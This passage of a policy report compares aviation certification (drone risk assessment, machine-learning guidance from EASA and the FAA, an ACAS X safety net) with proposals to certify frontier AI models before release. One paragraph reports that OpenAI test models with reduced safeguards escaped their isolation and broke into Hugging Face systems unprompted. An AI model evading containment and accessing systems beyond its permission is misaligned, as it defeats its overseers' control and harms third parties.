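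Approval by operation also makes more sense when operations vary widely. Airliners all do roughly the same job, so a single list of requirements fits them well, but a drone may spray a vineyard in the morning and inspect a bridge in the afternoon. JARUS offers SORA for cases where traditional certification may be inappropriate or disproportionate to the risk. But when many operators want to do the same thing, assessing each one separately is wasteful. EASA therefore publishes predefined risk assessments for some common operations, and EU law contains standard scenarios with fixed conditions. In these cases, experience with individual approvals has gradually produced fixed criteria, although they apply only to a defined kind of flight.

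It is less clear which approach suits a design that nobody understands well. The FAA rewrote Part 23 partly to help new technology, but its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022) says the accepted methods are meant for traditional aeroplanes, not novel designs. An inventor still has to work out a method with the agency. SORA can accommodate an unfamiliar drone more easily, because an operator can fly it over empty land while learning how it behaves. EASA accepts an approach based on functional tests only up to level III. Test flights can reveal common faults but, as with airliners, they seldom reveal rare ones.

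Limiting where a drone may fly limits the harm it can do, even if nobody understands its software, because a falling drone can hurt only the people near it. A language model that anyone can use from anywhere would be harder to limit this way, though restricting what it may do in a particular product has a somewhat similar effect.

### The burden on the regulator

The main objection to flexible rules is that the regulator has to judge more. An inspector can easily check whether an aeroplane stopped spinning within one turn, but deciding whether it has a "tendency" to leave controlled flight takes more expertise. Two inspectors may also disagree. The FAA delayed the new Part 23 by eight months, partly to train its own engineers and those in industry.

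European authorities have had similar trouble with SORA. After nearly four years of using the earlier version, operators and national authorities wanted ambiguities resolved, and EASA warned that leaving the text unchanged would lead countries to apply it differently. It received 855 comments on its draft of the new version, most of them requests for clearer responsibilities, such as which company had to supply which evidence. Under the new version, countries still disagree about which airspace has so few crewed aircraft that it belongs in air risk class a. An authority can also raise the class if it thinks the standard one is too low, or accept mitigations that are not on the list. That discretion lets it respond to local facts, but an operator can't be sure that an argument accepted in one country will be accepted in another.

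Calculating the ground class still involves judgment, because population density depends on the size of the map's squares. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, from the engineering consultancy Egis, reports that the drone operator FlyingBasket found a problem with detailed population maps. Suppose 400 people live in a hamlet in the corner of an otherwise empty square kilometre. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the density is 400 per square kilometre and our drone's ground class is 5. On a map with 200-metre squares, the hamlet could fit in one square with a density of 10,000 per square kilometre, and the class would be 7. Both maps are accurate. The hamlet is that crowded, but the drone might spend only a few seconds above it. EASA recommends 200-metre squares for low flights, which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't settle which map measures risk better.

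The safety target is uncertain as well. In *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK CAA assumes that applications using its version of SORA meet the target, while it works with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind it. Like the airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours, the target is not a measured accident rate.

Authorities can reduce their workload by relying on declarations, as EASA does at the lower levels. The applicant must still have the evidence, but the authority might not look at it unless it has a reason to. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable for low-harm cases, and a crop survey over empty fields is one. Flights at the higher levels can cause more harm, so they need more outside checks.

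Regulators also have to use judgment under prescriptive rules, as the special conditions and exemptions under the old Part 23 show. In the United States, drone operators have generally needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA has proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, but Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

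## How aviation is adapting certification to machine learning

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but in machine learning they give a training procedure many examples, and it adjusts a model's weights until the outputs match the examples. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions in which the weights are the multipliers. Aircraft makers are interested in networks for tasks that nobody can write exact rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but certification normally starts from exact rules.

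### Why a neural network fits DO-178C badly

A hypothetical runway detector might have a high-level requirement to find the runway in daylight from three nautical miles away. DO-178C would then call for low-level requirements, but nobody could write one for the brightness of a particular pixel. The developer instead collects perhaps 100,000 labelled photographs, which partly serve as requirements. If no photograph shows a runway under snow, nobody has really specified how the detector should handle snow, even though the written requirement seems to include it.

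Tracing each part of the software to a requirement doesn't work either. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that humans can't interpret the individual weights of a deep network, which makes it hard to link a weight to a requirement. If assessors applied DO-178C's rule against untraceable code literally to weights, they would have to reject the whole network.

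Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because a network's code has few branches for the tests to miss. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. For the runway detector, that test could be a photograph with no runway in it.

A "frozen" network, one that no longer learns, can give the same output every time it receives the same input, according to a glossary published by The Air Current, an aviation news service. But its behavior on untested inputs is harder to establish. If the detector finds the runway in 99.9% of the test photographs, that figure describes only those photographs. The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on AI for air traffic control, acknowledges that the agency's current practices do not support this kind of probabilistic evidence.

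### Europe: standards first

EASA has tried to settle its terms and objectives before approving the first products. It published AI roadmaps in 2020 and 2023, and since 2021 it has issued a series of concept papers that describe what it expects from applicants and sort AI systems by how much authority they have. The table combines the 2024 concept paper with a summary that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

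| AI level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supplies information or suggests a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions automatically | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely, or is not involved |

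These levels are separate from design assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system that gives pilots bad advice during a landing could cause more harm than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs.

EASA's main technical idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to training. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle new data, and tolerate disturbances.

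For the runway detector, the developer would first define the operational design domain, including the types of runway, the weather and the angles of approach, and then check that the photographs cover that domain and have correct labels. After training, the developer tests the network on photographs not used in training and on blurred or otherwise disturbed images. The developer must then show that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, which may differ considerably from the machines used for training. Conventional software and system testing follows. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA calls its version W-shaped because it adds a second V for the data and training.

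The hardest objective is to quantify how much worse the network might perform on unseen data than on its training data. Statistical theory offers upper bounds on this drop, but EASA accepts that they are typically too loose for large networks. The concept paper acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the other objectives either. Where people cannot understand a network's inner workings well enough, EASA expects extra measures to address the remaining risk.

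For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at design assurance levels A or B. It accepts networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is one part of a larger system.

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments as of 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

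In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

### The United States: applications first

The FAA began serious work on machine learning around 2022, somewhat later than EASA, and published a roadmap in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the FAA's approach as using the existing rules wherever they are adequate, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and working out new methods on real projects.

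The roadmap distinguishes learned from learning systems. Developers finish training a learned system before installation, and it doesn't change afterward. A learning system keeps changing in service, so after a month of flying it may differ from the system the FAA examined. The FAA will start with learned systems. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the roadmap calls for additional oversight of learning systems, including monitoring while they run.

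Where the existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an issue paper, a document the agency also uses for other novel features. The first notable case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The company chose this function as an easy case, at level D, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation.

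Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of how it had collected the training data and trained the network, and test results. They then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The FAA held the network to the usual level of assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that the existing process can handle machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and the conclusion seems fair only for functions as undemanding as this one. The case shows that the FAA can agree on a method for a small network giving optional advice, but it provides little evidence about a network that lands the aircraft.

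Starting with standards has a different weakness, because the regulator must guess what evidence developers will be able to produce. As a result, EASA has published objectives that current technology may not meet. But every manufacturer can read these objectives, whereas an issue paper is an agreement about one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both agencies to publish more detailed papers on common uses so that other companies know what to expect. The American approach seems better for learning which evidence is useful, and the European one for giving many companies the same instructions.

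The two approaches overlap in practice. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, and the FAA's roadmap relies on industry standards for the longer term. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, though EASA lists none in its September 2026 summary. If the agencies don't converge, a manufacturer could have to certify the same network twice, and the cost might keep useful safety equipment off aircraft.

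### The joint standard

American and European regulators are most likely to converge on a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing it since 2019. Like DO-178C, it would become an accepted means of compliance once the regulators recognised it.

The draft standard adds a layer, called the machine learning constituent, between the whole system and its individual software and hardware components. A constituent consists of one or more trained models and the conventional software that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. The draft standard covers the constituent's requirements, data, training and testing. DO-178C still governs the code that runs the finished model, so engineers keep their usual methods where those methods are suitable.

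According to The Air Current, the first version covers only frozen models produced by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it is limited to levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A or B. Language models would mostly fall outside its scope, since developers train them largely on unlabelled text and then often use reinforcement learning.

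It isn't clear whether the standard has been published. The committee first aimed for the autumn of 2022, and by 2025 the target had slipped to mid-2026. A German research paper completed after June 2026 still calls the standard forthcoming, but only in passing.

Both regulators had reservations about the draft. EASA worried that it would arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objected that it focuses on how companies develop a model and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model and show that it meets them. These would cover how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how much error to expect in use, how strongly a small change in the input affects the output, and what happens outside the operational design domain. This would be a big change from DO-178C's focus on the development process, but it makes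 sense because a careful process is weaker evidence when nobody can read the trained model.

### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

Researchers have worked out one application, collision avoidance, in unusual detail. Many aircraft carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close but often gives unnecessary alerts. To build its intended successor, ACAS X, engineers had a computer score every possible instruction in every situation on a fine grid. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the highest score.

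The resulting table is too big for a current flight computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after heavy reduction, the system needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while the current flight computer it cites has about half a gigabyte. Other researchers had therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. But a network gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send a pilot towards the other aircraft.

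One response is mathematical proof. A program called Reluplex was used to prove ten safety properties of early ACAS X networks. However, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a network can have all ten properties and still differ from the table in many places.

A safety net is a simpler way to guarantee that the network agrees with the table. After training, engineers run the network on every point of the grid and compare its answers with the table. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct instruction in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, the system uses the stored instruction, and otherwise it uses the network's. The system therefore matches the original table at every grid point, so a less accurate network is just as safe, although it needs a longer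 list.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal version gives the pilot instructions to turn, and the vertical version gives instructions to climb or descend. Each uses a set of small networks. The horizontal version has 40, one for each combination of eight values for the time to closest approach and five possible previous instructions.

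| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size (1 MiB is about a million bytes) | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The list for the vertical version contains about 800,000 exceptions and takes up over 99% of the space. Both versions would fit on the flight computer. On a desktop workstation, both produced an answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and ACAS X needs only one answer a second.

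The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. In most machine learning this would be a serious mistake, because a network that has memorised its training examples may fail on new ones. Here the grid contains every case, so the researchers want the networks to memorise it. This also deals with EASA's hardest objective, because on the grid there are no unseen data on which the system could do worse.

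The guarantee does not extend to the space between grid points. There, the original table-based system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points, while the safety net uses only the nearest point. An earlier group had verified whole regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of coverage to future work.

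Their memory figures should also be read with care. They compare the safety nets with the 4 gigabytes that ACAS X needs, but the simplified versions are much smaller problems. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, whereas the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A plain table storing only the best instruction for each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets in both cases. The networks would be worth having only for something closer to the full horizontal system, which the researchers estimate at 1.2 billion points for each of its parts. They haven't tested a safety net at that scale, and they describe their work as a demonstration of the method.

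Level C seems to be the highest assurance level that anyone has reached with machine learning. Christensen and colleagues cite research projects, including one that recognises runway signs, which showed that machine learning could satisfy conventional development assurance up to that level. These projects were demonstrations and did not bring approval to carry passengers. The method the FAA approved for Collins is for level D. A wrong instruction from ACAS X could be catastrophic, so a network in that role would probably need a level that EASA does not yet accept. A safety net might be a good argument for an exception, since an assessor could check every answer without understanding the network.

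However, it works only because ACAS X comes with a complete table of correct answers. No such table exists for the runway detector, let alone for a language model.

### Examining an AI like a pilot

In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chairman of the SAE committee working on the joint standard, proposed modelling the certification of AI systems on that of human pilots. Regulators license pilots even though they can't inspect how a pilot's brain makes decisions. The pilot goes to ground school and flight school, then takes a check ride, a flight in which an examiner watches the candidate perform set manoeuvres and handle problems. Roboff compared ground school to the training data, which must represent the real world well enough, and the check ride to tests in a simulator.

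The proposal avoids the tracing problem. But an examiner can learn a lot from one flight only because so much is already known about people. A candidate who lands well has the eyesight and common sense to recognise a runway even after its markings are repainted. Pilots are also known to get tired, fall ill and lose practice, so aviation limits their working hours and requires medical examinations and repeat tests. A network that performs the same landing may rely on some feature of the image that no human would notice, and it may fail when that feature changes. A successful check ride is therefore much weaker evidence about a network than about a person.

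Engineers could compensate with far more testing. A simulator can put a network through millions of landings, and the results apply to every identical copy, whereas each human pilot has to be examined separately. But the copies also share every weakness the tests miss, as do two flight-control computers running the same program. The simulator's builders also have to anticipate the conditions that might cause trouble, which is hardest when the system's mistakes are unlike their own.

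The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as a person. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the roadmap, responsibility must stay with the designers and developers, who will have to show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. Passing an examination would not be enough. Still, the FAA and EASA have both adopted much of what Roboff suggested. EASA asks whether the training data represent the conditions of use, and the FAA wants direct evidence of how the finished model performs, but both also expect developers to show how they built the model.

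## The case for certifying frontier models before release

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed regulating the largest AI models along the lines of the FAA. He compared these models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Aviation regulators, however, have so far accepted machine learning only in small networks that perform undemanding tasks.

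This was a change from Anthropic's earlier support for laws that mainly required transparency, such as California's SB 53. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a strict law might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic credits with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Those findings are good evidence of a danger from cyberattacks, but the June essay's claims about biological weapons and models escaping human control were still forecasts.

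Some later evidence about control comes from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes an incident during the company's internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

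### Why check before release

Some harms may be too large to learn from by trial and error. Suppose each new frontier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that killed a million people. After 20 releases, there would be a 98% chance that no such attack had happened. The safety record would then look excellent, even though the expected toll was 1,000 deaths per release. Learning from accidents was tolerable in aviation because even a terrible crash killed hundreds of people, not millions.

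A release can also be hard to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, though it can't take back what users have already learned from it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The FAA could ground every American 787 because it knew who owned them, but nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model's weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in current regulation. The argument for certification before release is therefore strongest for models with published weights, and for hosted models it depends on how quickly someone could do irreversible damage.

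Every product built on a model also inherits its dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the homework helper, the triage tool and the invoice agent built on it all have that ability, behind whatever safeguards each customer has added. An attacker needs to find only the product with the weakest safeguards. Rules for each use are little help, because someone planning an attack won't apply for approval of that use. Checking the model itself is also less work. Salvador (2024) points out in *Certified Safe* that training a frontier model costs so much that a regulator would have only a few to examine.

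Competition can also discourage safety testing, because a developer that spends two extra months on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. Salvador adds that the developer gets the rewards while everybody bears the risks. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on every competitor, at least within the country that passed it.

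Lawsuits could in principle have a similar effect by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a catastrophe might cost it no more than a much smaller disaster that also bankrupted it.

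Finally, buyers can't check safety for themselves. Salvador cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug that an American company sold in 1937, mainly for children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

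Similarly, customers of an AI company can tell whether a model's answers are useful, but not whether the model would help a determined attacker. They also have less reason to find out than the patients had, because most victims of an attack would be other people.

Other large companies now support some version of this case. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI wants public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Critics suspect regulatory capture when companies ask for rules that smaller rivals might struggle to meet.

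These arguments give good reasons for someone outside the company to check for catastrophic capabilities early, but they don't show that release is the right time to do it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a check at release would have come too late.

### Type certification applied to a model

Salvador's scheme deals with that problem by starting before training. It is the most complete attempt to apply aircraft type certification to AI.

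1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computing applies to the regulator for a training authorisation. The application describes the model, the timetable, the abilities the developer expects at each stage, and the agreed safety and security measures, which somebody must verify.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile the two sides write a certification basis, which lists what the model must satisfy before anyone may legally deploy it, and a certification plan with a set of experiments for each item.
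3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model satisfies every item, the regulator issues a deployment card. This states the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model and the safety measures it must maintain afterwards.

One item on the list might be that the model must not help people without biological training complete a step towards a weapon that they couldn't complete with a search engine. An experiment could test this by giving the same laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without. The deployment card might then allow the developer to offer the model from its own servers, with a filter on biology questions, but not to publish the weights. Some small aeroplanes are certified with similar limits, which allow them to fly but not in icing conditions.

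The certification basis and the agreed experiments come almost unchanged from aviation. Because copies of a model are identical, a regulator wouldn't need anything like aviation's production certificate or its inspection of each finished aircraft, as long as nobody altered the copies.

The training authorisation has no equivalent in aircraft certification. A manufacturer doesn't need the FAA's approval to start building a prototype, and an airliner in a hangar endangers few people. But someone could steal a model as soon as it exists, and its developer could use it internally without telling the regulator. Salvador calls such unsanctioned deployment a major challenge for the scheme.

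The requirements would also be set later. An aircraft manufacturer knows most of its requirements when it applies, whereas Salvador's regulator would write them during training. That makes sense if new abilities can appear unexpectedly, but a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning which requirements its model had to meet, and it would have a strong interest in negotiating for fewer or weaker ones.

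The FAA also has decades of published rules to draw on, whereas nearly every requirement for a frontier model would be a special condition. Salvador counts producing a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments among the main difficulties, and urges policymakers to start defining what makes a model ready for release.

Salvador argues that approval works because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The earlier record is still remarkable, but approval was only one of its causes, and a new AI regulator would lack most of the others.

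### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that exceed both a computing threshold (10^25 operations) and at least one of two financial thresholds ($500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year). A company that used ten times as much computing but earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt. The financial thresholds protect small firms, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

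The framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. It leaves matters such as child safety and consumer protection to other laws.

A covered developer would test its models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. It would write its own safety framework, explaining how it evaluates the risks and decides what to release, and certify every year that it had followed the framework. When it released a significantly more capable model, it would publish a system card describing the model's abilities and the tests. It would also report publicly on its overall risks at least every six months, and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

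An independent evaluator would regularly review this work. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish an opinion on whether the developer had judged the risks correctly. To stop companies from choosing the least demanding evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers legislators several options. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

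- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible restraints on the agency. It might have to sue for every remedy, though perhaps it could get a temporary order if a catastrophe were imminent. It might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions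 in court.

None of this would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The system card comes out with the release, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, so the public could be using a model for months before an evaluator published an opinion on it. The agency could keep a developer's next model off the market because of a violation, but it would have no routine chance to examine each model before release. By contrast, the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

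The framework doesn't set a fixed pass mark either, because it doesn't define the test result at which a risk becomes "significant". The developer and the evaluator would judge that for each model. If both found the risk small, the agency could not overrule them, because it is barred from acting on its own assessment. If airliners were regulated this way, the manufacturer would write its own certification basis and an outside engineer would review its safety report. The FAA could intervene only if the paperwork or the review was defective, or if the manufacturer or the engineer had reported a serious danger. This is closer to a supplier's declaration with an independent review than to certification.

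The framework is thus weaker than what Amodei proposed in his essay, where he wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet "high standards of safety". Anthropic has a fair reason for not setting those standards, since it says that evaluating frontier models is a young discipline without enough mature independent evaluators. A numerical limit chosen today might be arbitrary. The restrictions on the agency also have a purpose, because an official with broad discretion could favour one company over another. But they make the framework rely heavily on the evaluator, and the agency might have no power to correct the evaluator's mistakes.

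### The draft bill and the November essay

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A judge would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington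 block?* (2026).

The draft has numbers where the framework has only "significant", but the numbers describe the size of the harm, not its probability. Two evaluators could agree that a model might help someone kill 50 people and still disagree about whether that was likely enough to matter. The word "imminent" narrows the power further. Someone who used a model to design a virus might need months in a laboratory to make it, so a court could find the risk serious but not imminent.

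In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft AI bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had told Politico that the bill represented its framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

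The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments; testing and auditing; evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees; speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then build still more capable ones. Amodei would let the government block risky training and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He presents federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

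Risk assessment and testing have close equivalents in type certification. Evaluators inside the company are more like inspectors of its quality system. The limits on the speed of development have no equivalent, because the FAA decides whether an airliner may carry passengers, not how soon its manufacturer may start work on a better one. The FAA has no need to regulate that pace, since an airliner can't design its successor. A model, however, can speed up AI research while only its developer has access to it, so that danger would arise before release.

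Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best practices at Anthropic woefully inadequate. The disagreement matters because certification assumes that developers can build a safe enough model and that an examiner can recognise one. If either assumption failed for future models, an honest certifier would have to refuse them all, which would be close to the pause that Amodei opposes.

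### Hazard levels from nuclear safety

In June, Amodei had already conceded that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and might then need stricter rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that names no author or organisation, starts from the nuclear comparison.

The proposal is modelled partly on how the US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard and requires safeguards for each category, and partly on laboratory biosafety levels. A laboratory handling harmless bacteria needs only basic precautions, while one handling Ebola needs sealed rooms and protective suits. Federal agencies and national laboratories would write a similar scale for AI models within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test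 it against real incidents.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during each model's development whether its safeguards matched its level. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before deployment.

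The table compares the three detailed proposals with an airliner's type certificate.

| | Type certificate | Salvador | Anthropic | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Every airliner design | Models above a computing threshold | Developers above computing and financial thresholds | The most advanced models |
| Who sets the requirements | The FAA | The regulator, during training | Mostly the developer, in its own safety framework | Federal agencies, for each hazard level |
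| Who checks | The FAA and its delegates | The regulator | An independent evaluator | Federal examiners inside the company |
| What counts as passing | Meeting every requirement, with no unsafe feature | Meeting every requirement | No fixed mark | Safeguards that match the hazard level |
| Approval before release | Yes | Yes, and before training | No | Not specified, though some defence AI needs testing first |
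| After release | Failure reports and binding directives | Continuing safety measures | Regular risk reports, incident reports and possible bans | Incident reports from defence contractors |

A hazard level determines how carefully a company must guard something that may be very dangerous, but doesn't establish that it is safe. A laboratory may legally keep the Ebola virus if it can contain it, and a company could likewise keep a model that could help design weapons if its security was strong enough. This approach would suit models that a developer uses only internally, which type certification handles poorly. It is less clear what a hazard level would mean for a model that millions of people use, and the document doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

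A hazard level would apply to the model in all its uses, whereas aviation's design assurance levels depend on the job a system does in a particular aircraft. This fits the argument that a model has the same dangerous capabilities wherever it is used.

Nuclear hazard categories are based largely on the amount of each radioactive material in a facility, which inspectors can measure. AI has no comparable quantity. Training compute is relatively easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their safeguards work. The agencies would have to base the levels on tests of the models themselves and would have six months to agree on them.

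## The case for standards tied to each use

Giving a model a single hazard level makes sense only if the model is equally dangerous in every use. Many safety engineers start instead with the job a system does and the people it could hurt. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Their example is a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety covers questions that extend beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. People who favour standards for each use think that most questions about AI safety are downstream and that certifying the model would not answer them.

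### Why a hazard needs a setting

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to calling a model safe because it does what its makers intended. Such a model meets its requirements, but a system can do that and still hurt people, as the Airbus accident at Warsaw showed.

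Safety engineers judge each hazard by how likely it is and how bad its effects would be, as they do with an airliner's failure conditions. An assessor can't estimate either for an AI model without knowing what it will be used for and who will use it.

Khlaaf therefore wants every assessment to begin with an operational design domain. For AI, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Assessors would work through the combinations and list the hazards in each. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data under-represent some skin tones. An average error rate for all patients could hide this problem.

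Khlaaf considers evaluating the overall safety of general-purpose models intractable because companies offer them for so many applications. She would require a separate assessment for each intended use. She too appeals to aviation, where nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. The comparison seems fair, since the FAA knows an airliner's intended use before certifying it.

Safety cases also start from a stated use and setting. The nuclear, defence and car industries, among others, have used them over the past six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid argue that every safety case should describe where the system will operate. They also point out that these descriptions reflect what humans understand about how conditions vary. Someone describing a hospital would probably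 list the languages its patients speak, but might not think of the abbreviations that only one ward uses.

### The same mistake in a hospital and on a film site

Suppose a model summarises documents, and 1 in 100 of its summaries contains a serious mistake, such as a dropped "not". A film site uses it to summarise reviews, and hospitals use it to summarise patients' notes for doctors. The film site and each hospital produce 1,000 summaries a day, so each gets ten with a serious mistake.

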